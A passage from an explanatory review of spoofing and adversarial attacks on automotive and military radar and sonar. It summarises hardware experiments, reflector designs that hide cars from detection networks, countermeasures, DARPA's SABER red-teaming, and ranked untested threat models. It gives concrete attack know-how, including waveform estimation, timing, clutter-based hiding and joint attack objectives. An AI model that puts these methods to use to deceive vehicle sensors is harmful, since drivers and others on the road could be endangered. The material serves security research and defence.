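These studies do not appear to measure how any single effect in the right-hand column changes the success rate. Shadows would almost certainly lower SAIPAS's rate. A bounce between a reflector and the hull could add another bright spot and cause the network to make more errors, though not in the way the attacker planned. Researchers could test both effects in a ray tracer such as RaySAR by adding the hull's shadow and the extra bounces to the published arrangements one at a time.

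Even that would be a simulation. According to the October 2026 version of *SAIPAS*, "no validated end-to-end physical flight implementations exist in the literature", which means nobody has published a test in which a radar flew past real reflectors and a network misread the resulting image.

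## Experiments with radar hardware

Most hardware experiments concern automotive radar, because researchers can test a car radar in a car park, while testing reflectors against a SAR network takes an aircraft or a satellite. Researchers call several of these attacks black-box, but they use the term in two ways. In research on spoofing, it means that the attacker does not know the radar's waveform and timing. In research on adversarial attacks, it means that the attacker lacks the neural network's weights and gradients. An attacker who has measured the waveform perfectly may therefore still know nothing about the network.

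### Waveform and network

A typical automotive radar sends a rapid series of chirps, each with a steadily rising frequency, and then pauses. Each series forms one frame. An echo arrives late, so its frequency lags behind that of the chirp the radar is sending at that moment. The radar mixes the two signals and measures the difference f. The distance to the object is

d = cf / (2S),

where c is the speed of light and S is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises. The change in phase from one chirp to the next gives the speed.

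If a false echo's frequency rises at the wrong rate, the beat frequency f does not stay constant and the echo's energy spreads over many distances. If the echo starts 20 nanoseconds late, the false object appears 3 metres too far away. Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, point out that the radar receives only a narrow band of frequencies at any instant, so chance interference is unlikely to produce a lasting false object. A spoofer usually has to know or measure the waveform and the moment each frame starts.

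These attacks do not require knowledge of a neural network. In *Who is in Control?* (2020), the attacker knows the type of radar, and therefore its waveform, but does not need to know the car's perception algorithm. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) does not give the attacker the waveform, but it assumes that the radar uses a standard processing chain without a neural network, in which a CFAR test finds detections and a simple algorithm groups neighbouring ones. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists signal spoofing and adversarial perturbations as separate weaknesses.

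### Spoofing a radar with a known waveform

Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, consider an attacker in the car ahead with a rear-facing radar. The attacker knows the victim's waveform and measures the true distance and speed between the two cars. It listens to the first few chirps to find the timing, then transmits its own chirps. Their delay sets the false distance, and the change in phase between them sets the false speed.

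According to Komissarov and Wool, the earlier attack in *Who is in Control?* used synchronised transmitters on both sides of a road to deceive a self-driving test car, and faked speed only by changing the distance from one measurement to the next. A radar that also measures speed from the phase could detect the inconsistency.

Komissarov and Wool ran their own test with two software-defined radios, which generate and process radio signals in software. The signals travelled through 15-metre cables at frequencies far below the automotive band. The setup was calibrated so that the cables appeared as a 60-metre gap, and the true relative speed was always zero. In one scenario, the car ahead seemed to brake sharply, with the measured distance falling from 60 metres to zero in about 3.5 seconds. In the other, it seemed to accelerate away.

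Komissarov and Wool ran each scenario 15 times. The intended distances and speeds were within one standard deviation of the measured averages, but the paper gives no success rate. The victim radar calculated distance and speed without a neural network and had no braking system.

Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, sent the attack through the air at automotive frequencies. They placed two identical radars 4 metres apart, both of a type that the car industry uses to test driver-assistance systems. One version of the attacker received timing signals from the victim through a cable, while the other knew the shape of the chirps but received no timing signals or feedback.

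Synchronising the two radars was difficult even with the cable, because their clocks ran at slightly different rates and the attacking radar needed a workaround to set its delays finely enough. The unsynchronised attacker sent chirps more often than the victim did, so some arrived while the victim was listening. The victim then reported several objects at different angles, moving slowly towards it. The attacker also raised the noise level enough to hide most real objects, although one version of the CFAR test still detected a strong corner reflector.

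Ordean and Garcia say that the unsynchronised attacker achieved significantly better results than the synchronised one. However, their equipment limited the synchronised attacker, so the comparison does not show that timing is unimportant. The unsynchronised attacker also had little control over the false objects, which moved at about 0.016 metres per second, or roughly a metre per minute. (The paper converts this to 0.5 km/h, which is almost nine times too high.) Imitating a car that brakes suddenly would take much finer control.

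The paper gives a false-alarm probability of 39%, presumably for each cell, for one of the victim radar's two CFAR tests. A radar with that setting would constantly report objects without any attack. But in a published example this test reported just one object, so the figure may not describe how the test actually behaved. Ordean and Garcia call the attack deterministic on the devices they tested, and they plot the results without giving a success rate. The victim again had no neural network.

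### Estimating an unknown waveform

The attacker in Hunt and colleagues' *MadRadar* has to work out the victim's waveform by listening. It records the victim's chirps, fits a straight line to the rising frequency of each one, and averages the results over many of them. It then predicts when the next frame will start. Six frames are enough for an attack. The attacker also has to know the position and speed of both the victim and any object it wants to hide.

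The system can add a false object in the same way as the earlier attacks. It hides a real object by surrounding it with false clutter, which raises the CFAR threshold until the object's return no longer exceeds it. The attacker makes a car appear to move by hiding the real car and adding a false one elsewhere.

The results at automotive frequencies come from simulation. In 95% of cases, *MadRadar* predicted the next frame accurately enough to place a false object within 2 metres of the intended distance. In a separate test of 100 scenarios, more than 90% of the attacked frames counted as successes. For a typical short-range radar, 90% of the distance errors among these successes were below 1.09 metres, but the mean error was 4.29 metres, so the other 10% must have averaged more than 30 metres.

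The physical prototype used software-defined radios operating well below the automotive band and could separate objects only if their distances from the radar differed by at least about 6 metres. Hunt and colleagues tested the estimation on 500 waveform settings and then ran 100 spoofing trials. In 90% of the trials, the false object was within 9.67 metres of the intended distance and 1.80 metres per second of the intended speed. A simulation of the same trials predicted the distance errors fairly well but underestimated the speed errors because it left out random phase fluctuations in the radio. The simulations at automotive frequencies appear to leave out these fluctuations too.

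Hunt and colleagues also tested the prototype on a road. In one test, the attacker and the victim were parked 15 metres apart while a car drove away at 9 metres per second. The attack began when the car was about 50 metres away, and the car immediately vanished from the victim's detections. In another test, the car seemed to turn round and approach. In a third, the attacker and the victim were both moving, and the attacker's car seemed to approach while it was pulling away. These were individual demonstrations, and the researchers processed the victim's recordings afterwards, so no car reacted to the false measurements.

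Good equipment makes the waveform easier to measure, so Graff and Humphreys asked whether an ordinary automotive radar, which receives only a narrow band at any instant, could measure it too. In their simulation, the attacker listens at one fixed frequency and records when the victim's chirps cross it. It repeats this at other frequencies to reconstruct the chirps. It then mixes the incoming signal with its own copy and corrects the copy's timing, slope and phase.

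The two simulated radars were 50 metres apart and in relative motion. Before the corrections, the received signal was spread over many distances, but afterwards half its power lay within a width of about 0.54 metres. Graff and Humphreys stopped before the attacker transmitted anything, so this width measures how well the attacker's copy matched the victim's chirps, not how accurately the attacker could place a false object.

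A reflecting device does not have to generate chirps that match the victim radar's, because it returns a copy of them. *mmSpoof* (2023) describes one that shifts the frequency of the returned signal, which changes the distance and speed the victim measures. The method requires no prior information about the radar, and the paper reports success with commercial radars in realistic driving scenarios.

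### Whether a false object fools a network

Spoofing can put a false object in a radar's measurements without making its neural network detect it. *TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the spoofing methods it investigated changed the radar's raw measurements but did not effectively fool the object-detection networks that processed them. Komissarov and Wool describe a similar finding for lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Simple spoofing did not fool a learned detector, and the attackers had to optimise their false points against it.

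A real car reflects radar from many surfaces, and the echoes form a pattern that these networks can learn. The networks that Zhu and colleagues describe take in several maps of distance and angle from successive moments, so they can also learn how the pattern changes. A basic spoofer produces a single compact peak, which is enough to pass a CFAR test, but a network may give the peak a low score for "car" and discard it.

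Hiding an object may fail against a neural network, because the clutter from *MadRadar* exploits the way CFAR averages neighbouring cells, and a network does not have to average them that way. *MadRadar* mentions neural networks as a possible way to detect the clutter, although Hunt and colleagues knew of no commercial radar that used one for this purpose.

A network could still be spoofed. An attacker could imitate several reflections of a real car, or the clutter might cause errors in a network trained without any. A direct comparison would run a CFAR detector and several detection networks on the same spoofed recordings. The three spoofing experiments with published victim-side measurements, by Komissarov and Wool, Ordean and Garcia, and Hunt and colleagues, all used victim radars without a neural network.

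An attacker who knows the waveform still needs precise timing to deliver an adversarial perturbation. If the perturbation has to combine with another car's echo in a particular phase, the timing error must be well below one cycle of the carrier wave. Spoofing tolerates much larger errors. A false car that appears 1 metre too far away is still convincing, although the timing is off by about 6.7 nanoseconds, which is more than 500 cycles at 77 GHz. Spoofing requires only the right change in phase from chirp to chirp, so the attacker doesn't need to know the absolute phase. Aligning a perturbation is easier if the attacker also transmits the echoes, as in Xing and colleagues' simulation.

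### Reflectors that hide a car from a network

Zhu and colleagues attacked the network with passive objects instead of a transmitter. Each object carries small metal surfaces tilted at different angles. A surface that faces the radar returns a strong echo, while one that faces away sends most of the energy elsewhere. The objects cover parts of a car and replace the echoes from those parts with stronger or weaker ones. These changes are meant to stop the network from detecting the car.

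The attacker chooses the number, size and position of the objects and the angle of each surface. Because the number of objects must be a whole number, Zhu and colleagues could not optimise all of these at once with a gradient. They alternated between adjusting the angles and adjusting the objects' number, size and position. The objects reflect the radar's own chirps, so the attacker does not need to synchronise with the radar.

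In physical tests, two objects disguised as signs on a car hid it from the network as the victim vehicle approached. Zhu and colleagues report a 93% success rate and say the objects worked against different backgrounds. These tests go further than the simulated reflectors in *SAIPAS* because a real radar received the altered echoes and a network processed them. The viewing direction is also fairly predictable when a victim drives up to a parked car, whereas a SAR system may view a vehicle from any side.

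Although the attacker does not need to estimate a waveform, the optimisation still needs a network to work against, either the victim model or a surrogate. With a surrogate, success would also depend on how well the design transfers, which can vary considerably between networks, as the pixel attacks on SAR images and gait spectrograms show. The 93% figure therefore does not measure the risk from an attacker who has never had access to a similar network.

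The tilted surfaces might also work partly as ordinary stealth, by weakening the car's total echo. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing the optimised objects against objects of the same size with random angles on the same car, and by repeating the test with a classical detector in place of the network. If the optimised objects fooled only the network, the cause would lie in what it had learned. If the classical detector also missed the car, replacing the network would not solve the problem.

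Hunt and colleagues note that earlier passive patches could not change the false object's position during an attack and had to be designed for a particular radar and environment. Zhu and colleagues' results address the dependence on the environment, but a fixed object still cannot adapt if the victim uses a different radar or network than the attacker expected.

When a radar is used to recognise human activity, its signal changes with every movement. A universal targeted attack on such radars, presented at the INFOCOM conference in 2023, is designed to use one perturbation to make many different recordings look like an activity the attacker has chosen. A transmitter would still have to synchronise the perturbation with the radar's chirps.

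*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) uses metasurfaces, which are thin surfaces engineered to control how they reflect waves. It cites 2025 work on manipulating reflections to deceive intrusion-detection radars. A surface that can change its reflections during an attack would overcome the main limitation of fixed patches, but an attacker who wanted to fool a neural network would still have to decide which reflections to produce.

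### What distance, motion and the number of radars allow

The spoofing tests cover a narrow range of conditions.

| Study | Known at the start | Hardware | Distance and motion | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komissarov and Wool | Waveform, true distance and speed | Two software-defined radios | Cable; no relative motion | Match with intended curves |
| Ordean and Garcia | Chirp shape | Two identical automotive-grade radars | 4 metres; fixed | False objects visible in plots |
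| Hunt and colleagues | Positions and speeds, but not the waveform | Software-defined radios | 15 metres when parked; also two moving cars | Error in distance and speed; demonstrations |
| Graff and Humphreys | General type of waveform | None; simulation | 50 metres; relative motion | Match with the victim's chirps |

The short distances are less of a weakness than they may seem, because the attacker's signal travels only one way and its power advantage over an echo grows with distance. Ordean and Garcia found that a distance such as 10 metres made the attack easier to control. Over longer distances, an attacker would more likely struggle with positioning, line of sight and timing.

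Nearby objects are harder to hide. When Hunt and colleagues simulated an attacker 75 metres from the victim, the chance of detecting a car dropped steeply once the car was about 25 metres away, roughly where the attacker's signal was as strong as the car's echo. A closer car returns a much stronger echo, so the attack works least well on the closest cars, which an emergency braking system most urgently needs to detect.

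The experiments include little of the motion found in real driving, which limits their conclusions. The delay stays constant in a cable test, and with two fixed radars an experimenter can adjust the attack until it works. The drives with *MadRadar* show that an attacker can follow a moving victim, but at a lower frequency and with coarser resolution than an automotive radar. They do not include a bend, a lane change or a third car that briefly blocks the signal. All three spoofing experiments also place the attacker in a direction that suits the attack. Hunt and colleagues assume that the attacker is already at the angle where the false object should appear.

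Repeated runs on one radar design give little evidence about how an attack would perform on others. Hunt and colleagues tested hundreds of waveform settings on a single design of software-defined victim radar, so their results support the claim that the estimator can handle different settings, but not that it can handle filters, antennas and software from different manufacturers. Ordean and Garcia used identical hardware for attacker and victim, which may have made the chirps easier to match. Even if all 15 runs of a scenario in Komissarov and Wool's test had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level.

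### Countermeasures

Hunt and colleagues tested a defence that shifts the start of each radar frame by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one microsecond. An attacker who predicts the usual start time then misplaces the false object by around 150 metres in a typical frame, and the object's apparent position jumps between frames. In the road test with parked radars, the shifts made the false detections much less accurate.

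The attacker could still hide the real car. After detecting the random shifts, the modified *MadRadar* spread its clutter over about 1,000 metres of distance and a wide range of speeds, so the attack no longer depended on knowing exactly when the frame began. The defence therefore forced the attacker to switch from precise spoofing to something closer to jamming. Clutter that wide should be easier to notice, and a car that recognises jamming can slow down or rely on other sensors. The test did not measure whether the victim could recognise it.

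A secret signal pattern helps protect a radar only if it keeps changing. In Graff and Humphreys' simulation, the victim radar applied a random phase code to its chirps but repeated the same code in every frame, and the attacker learned it. If the code changed every frame, learning the previous one would not help the attacker, who could still return a copy of the current signal, as a reflecting device does.

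These studies did not test the other proposed defenses on hardware. Komissarov and Wool suggest random phases, but Ordean and Garcia do not expect them to be very effective against their own attack unless the radar also filters its signals. Both teams consider random frequency changes promising and note that the evidence comes from numerical simulations. Both also suggest checking for unusual signal strength. A spoofer that listens before transmitting might leave a few weak chirps at the start of a frame, but Komissarov and Wool warn that weather or fading could produce similar changes.

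Komissarov and Wool argue that other sensors, such as cameras and lidar, could contradict a false radar measurement, except in bad weather, when the radar may be the only reliable sensor. Ordean and Garcia are more sceptical because safety rules favour acting when any one sensor reports a danger. Under such a rule, a camera would not stop the car from braking for a false object, but it could still detect a real car that the attacker had hidden from the radar.

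## Deployed systems and the threat models still untested

Most of the radars in the hardware experiments had no neural network, and the experimenters had usually set up the radars themselves. There is even less public information about learned models in service, and much of it comes from a single DARPA research programme that is only partly about radar.

### What is on record about systems in service

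Outsiders can't easily tell which sensors in service use a neural network, or for what. A vehicle advertised as AI-enabled may run a network on its radar data, or only on its camera images. Hunt and colleagues knew of no commercial car radar that used a network to recognise false clutter. Developers have begun to put sonar networks on autonomous underwater vehicles. Aubard and colleagues, two of whom work for OceanScan, a maker of such vehicles, surveyed research on sonar networks and found that it has neglected robustness.

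According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, researchers have usually tested attacks on military AI in general under much tighter control than a battlefield would allow, and nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. DARPA writes that the security risks of these systems "remain largely unknown".

The lack of demonstrated attacks on deployed systems is weak evidence that they are safe, because few people have had the means to look for weaknesses. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says in a DARPA article that there is no well-developed way to assess deployed battlefield systems for such weaknesses.

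It also does not mean that no attack has taken place. DARPA's statements concern tests and do not review accident reports, recalls or manufacturers' records. A successful attacker would have little reason to announce the attack, and the victim might log it as an ordinary misclassification. An investigator would probably need the raw radar recording to tell the difference, and the system may not keep it.

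Secrecy is a third possible reason for the lack of published results. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes SABER as a Secret programme. Participants in its field exercises need a security clearance and DARPA's approval to publish. Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no test results. The work may still be under way, since Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract only in May 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. If neither contract leads to published results, outsiders will not know whether the attacks failed or worked so well that the results were withheld.

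### What SABER will test

DARPA's call for proposals *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) plans two red-team exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the other, it tries to make rotary-wing drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance. Each exercise lasts nine months, with field experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The month-one experiment uses only existing attack methods, as a baseline.

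DARPA's red-team exercises are more realistic than most published tests. The red team receives no weights or passwords in advance, although it may try to steal them. DARPA plans to compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". The government may also supply a surrogate system, which could be used to measure how well attacks transfer to the real one.

The two exercises may still reveal little about learned radar, and neither covers sonar. According to DARPA, the ground vehicle will probably carry radar as well as cameras, lidar and satellite navigation, while the drones will probably have only optical and thermal cameras. A vehicle can also carry a radar whose data never reach a neural network.

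Official test guidance does not fill the gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models are sensitive to small input changes. It also notes that frequent changes to a system make it harder to generalise from a particular test. It recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour.

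Bertuca (2025) reports in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the Pentagon's operational test office lacks suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and electronic warfare. For civilian sensing, Han and colleagues call for security standards specific to radio-frequency systems.

### Nine untested threat models

The table ranks nine threat models by how easily someone could get into the attacker's position and how much the test result would change the assessment of a real system. The order is a judgement, and the owner of a particular system might well choose a different one.

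| Rank and threat model | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can place or transmit | What the victim does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret data and preprocessing | Its own vehicles and the general type of radar | Reflectors, altered surfaces or a signal | Classifies with a network trained on private measurements |
| 2. Tracking | A similar network that judges single frames | Reflectors, or a signal lasting several seconds | Acts only on evidence from many frames |
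| 3. Fusion and multistatic sensing | A surrogate for one of the sensors | Objects or signals that reach one or more sensors | Combines several sensors |
| 4. Retraining | An earlier version of the network | A perturbation prepared for that version | Runs a newer version |
| 5. Visible feedback | A surrogate, and how the radar or vehicle reacts | A few prepared perturbations | Brakes, changes mode or does nothing |
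| 6. Changing waveform | The possible waveforms but not the next one | Reflectors or a signal | Switches waveform between frames |
| 7. Transfer between sonars | Recordings from another brand of sonar | Objects on the seabed or altered ship noise | Classifies images or sounds |
| 8. Network and classical test | The test, and the network or a surrogate | A signal through the antennas | Compares the two answers |
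| 9. Emitters against a DoA network | The array's layout but not its calibration | One to three emitters | Estimates angles |

A search of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found two papers on attacks against DoA networks but no test of the emitter threat model in the last row. The other eight threat models appear untested because none of the radar and sonar studies described so far ran the necessary experiment. No dedicated search covered these eight, so published tests may exist.

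### Secret data, tracking and fusion

Almost any outsider attacking a military classifier will lack its training data and not know how it crops, scales and filters its input. The closest test of these conditions, Peng and colleagues' attack with simulated SAR images, used matching viewing angles and did not include unknown preprocessing.

A stricter experiment would need two teams. The defenders would measure a set of vehicles, train a classifier and keep everything secret. The attackers would get public information and access to the vehicles, and commit to one reflector arrangement per vehicle before seeing any results. Further rounds could reveal the preprocessing, the data, or both, to measure how much each secret protects the classifier. Random arrangements of the same reflectors would serve as a control. With a success rate near 30%, 100 independent passes would give a margin of error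 of about 9 percentage points, but multiple frames from one pass would not count as independent. The threat model in which attackers have no inside information ranks first because it describes the ordinary outsider, and because a low success rate would make the results for better-informed attackers much less alarming.

Tracking ranks next because a radar seldom acts on a single frame. Suppose the tracker reports an object once it has detections in three out of five frames, and the object approaches for 50 frames, or ten separate groups of five. An attack that hides the object in 67% of frames would keep it unreported for the whole approach only 10% of the time, compared with 97% for an attack that hides it in 93% of frames.

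These figures assume that frames are independent, which is unlikely. A reflector that works from one angle will probably work in the next frame too, so successes come in runs. Two attacks with the same success rate per frame could therefore have very different effects over a whole approach.

Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They used objects to hide a car from an approaching vehicle whose network took several successive radar maps as input. In SAR research, Gao and colleagues point out that even attacks based on physical scatterers start from a single static image and do not model how the perturbation changes as the target moves. An experimenter could begin by passing attacked recordings through a standard tracker, then repeat the test with a moving vehicle. The test should measure the share of approaches in which the tracker fails to report the object in time to brake.

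Gao and colleagues cite a white-box attack on fusion networks, which combine different remote-sensing sources, but an outsider would have to fool such a network without access to its weights. DARPA says SABER's red team will have to consider effects on multiple sensors.

The difficulty of attacking a system with several sensors depends on the rule that combines them. If a car brakes whenever either its radar or its camera reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide an obstacle but only one to make the car brake for nothing. Experiments should therefore attack the radar alone, the camera alone and both together, under several such rules.

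Multistatic radar, in which receivers at different places pick up echoes from the same transmitter, adds a physical obstacle for attackers. A receiver well to the side of the transmitter may hardly detect a corner reflector. An emitter can reach all the receivers, but its signals arrive with delays set by its real position, so a false object may appear in inconsistent places unless the emitter can send each receiver a separately timed signal. Researchers could test this by adding a second receiver to an existing reflector or spoofing experiment and gradually moving it away from the transmitter.

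### Updates, feedback and changing waveforms

An attacker may buy or capture a unit, extract its network and prepare a perturbation, but the owner may install an update before the attacker uses it. Coda and colleagues tested transfer between training runs of the same design, but on speech and household devices. In Peng and colleagues' SAR experiments, training the surrogate and the victims on different subsets of the data reduced transfer. Real updates may also bring new data, a new architecture or new preprocessing.

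If every update preserved 80% of the previous success rate, 51% of the original rate would remain after three updates and 11% after ten. But the decline may level off if every version learns the same weakness from the same data. An experiment could craft perturbations on one version and test them on later ones. The first of these would change only the random starting weights, the next would add data, and the last would change the design. The experiment should also include a version trained on adversarial examples, since a defender may update a model in response to known attacks. A manufacturer with an archive of old models could run this cheaply, without new hardware. SABER may also produce relevant evidence, because DARPA plans to include a retraining pipeline in the exercises.

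Watching a system's behaviour helps mainly an attacker who has several perturbations to choose from. Kim and colleagues' attacker watched a radio's behaviour, but only to label training data for its surrogate. A radar test could use a car on a closed track and ten reflector arrangements, each designed using a different surrogate. The attackers would see only whether the car braked, while the experimenters would also record the network's output.

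The attacker may not need many passes. If one arrangement works in 60% of passes and another in 40%, 20 passes with each will identify the better one about 90% of the time. Testing ten arrangements this way takes 200 passes, or less than seven hours at two minutes each. Arrangements with closer success rates would take many more passes to tell apart. The experiment should also include passes without an arrangement, because the car may brake for other reasons. The threat is most plausible for a product that the attacker can observe repeatedly without arousing suspicion.

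Changing a radar's waveform hinders an attacker who uses a transmitter more than one who uses a reflector. If the radar uses a phase code with 1,000 steps, a transmitted copy of an old, unrelated code has about a thousandth of the peak power of a copy of the current code after the matched filter. A perturbation designed to put a precise pattern on the radar map would therefore largely disappear.

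Hunt and colleagues tested random changes in frame timing, and Graff and Humphreys simulated a repeated phase code, but neither victim used a neural network. The missing experiment would combine a network with a radar that chooses unpredictably among several waveforms. It would compare attacks from a transmitter that knows only the previous waveform, a device that returns the current one, and a set of reflectors. Noise of equal power, used as a control, would show whether the attack's pattern still mattered. Changing the waveform can affect reflectors too, because bandwidth affects how finely the radar separates them. Gao and colleagues list perturbations that work at different resolutions as an open problem.

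### Sonar, classical checks and direction finding

Transfer between sonar systems ranks seventh mostly because an attacker has to work under water, where it is hard to place objects precisely and check the result. The consequences could still be serious for a navy that relies on a neural network to find mines. The published attacks on side-scan images and ship noise used the target model's gradients. Aubard and colleagues note that, with no standard public dataset, researchers have trained their models on different data from different equipment, so even the models' accuracy without an attack is hard to compare.

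To measure transfer, a survey team could tow two brands of side-scan sonar over the same objects and train two network designs on each brand's images. The team could then craft perturbations on one network and test them on the other three, which would differ from it in brand, design or both. This would separate the effect of the equipment from that of the network design. If the digital perturbations still worked on the other brand, the team could place panels on the seabed and repeat the survey. In the equivalent test for passive sonar, a ship would play an altered sound while two different hydrophone systems recorded it.

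Checking the network's output with a classical test is a promising defence, but Wang and Sahay never attacked their likelihood-ratio test directly. Because the test determines the final answer, an attacker who wants that answer to be wrong needs to fool only the test, which has no secret weights. Wang and Sahay acknowledge that fooling only the network can still slow the receiver, which has to restart its processing each time the network and the test disagree.

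Fooling both matters if the system treats disagreement as a sign of attack. To hide a signal, an experimenter could search for the perturbation δ that maximises

L(x + δ, y) − λ · max(0, T(x + δ) − γ),

where L is the network's loss for the true answer y, T is the test's largest value over the recording x, γ is its detection threshold and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if the test also misses the signal. The experiment should compare this joint attack with attacks on the network alone and on the test alone, at equal power and with only signals that an emitter could send. It needs nothing more than a computer. The threat model ranks low because so few systems are known to use this defence, but anyone who plans to install one should run the experiment first.

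In the last threat model, a few emitters attack a DoA network on a real array, whose sensors have small, unknown amplitude and phase errors. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work that trained networks for imperfect arrays, but their own attacks, like Wang and Sahay's, assumed an attacker with far more freedom than a distant emitter has.

A rough calculation suggests that calibration is not the attacker's main difficulty. If the sensors' phase errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ radians, a perturbation designed for a perfect array keeps on average a fraction e^(−σ²/2) of its first-order effect, provided the network's gradient stays the same. That fraction is 98.5% for a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 87% for 30 degrees. The phase of an emitter whose signal must combine with someone else's is much more uncertain.

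Researchers could train a network on recordings from a real eight-antenna array and build the surrogate from a simulated perfect array. They would transmit the attack from one, two and three positions, with and without knowledge of the calibration, and compare the angle errors with those caused by unrelated signals of equal power. Running ESPRIT and the likelihood-ratio test on the same recordings would show whether the weakness lies in the network. The attack ranks last because it needs accurate synchronisation and may achieve little more than an ordinary second source would.

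### When jamming or a decoy is cheaper

A sceptic could object that an attacker has no reason to use adversarial attacks. Noise jamming requires no surrogate and still works after the network has been retrained. A good decoy can fool a network, a classical detector and a human analyst, and a crew can hide a tank from a satellite by parking it under a roof. Black-box perturbations, by comparison, usually have low success rates and take too long to compute for real-time use, as Gao and colleagues observe.

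The objection is strongest for a single use. Suppose preparing an adversarial attack costs F, each use costs a, and the attack succeeds with probability p. Jamming costs j per use and succeeds with probability q. Over n uses, the adversarial attack is cheaper per success if

F/n + a < (p/q) · j.

In an invented example, jamming costs 10 units per use and succeeds 90% of the time, while an adversarial attack costs 2 units per use and succeeds 45% of the time. The adversarial attack succeeds half as often, so it matches jamming's cost per success at 5 units per use, which leaves 3 units per use for preparation. If preparation costs 300 units, the attacker needs more than 100 uses to come out ahead. If the defender retrained the network or changed the waveform after 50 uses, the attacker would lose money.

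Cost per success leaves out what happens after the attack. An operator facing noise jamming knows that someone is interfering and roughly from which direction, and some missiles home in on jammers. If the radar instead labels a military truck as a civilian one, nobody may react. An attacker who needs the victim to keep trusting the radar could accept a much lower success rate, though reflectors that show up as bright spots in an image may still alert an analyst.

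An adversarial attack may also be worthwhile when the attacker cannot transmit. Reflectors need no power and work whenever a satellite passes, even when the crew is absent. A decoy has the same advantage but usually adds a false vehicle and leaves the real one visible. A roof hides the vehicle, but the vehicle has to stay under it.

Attackers gain the most from preparing an attack on mass-produced sensors. If thousands of cars use the same radar and network, an attacker can spread the cost of preparation over all of them and can buy one to practise on. A military radar produced in small numbers, with private data and frequent updates, offers much less return, and an attacker who only wants to blind it would normally do better with a jammer.

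SABER could replace the invented figures with real ones. DARPA will score its red team on performance, cost and time. If the team also ran plain jamming and simple decoys against the same vehicle, the scores would show whether attacking the network was worth the extra work.
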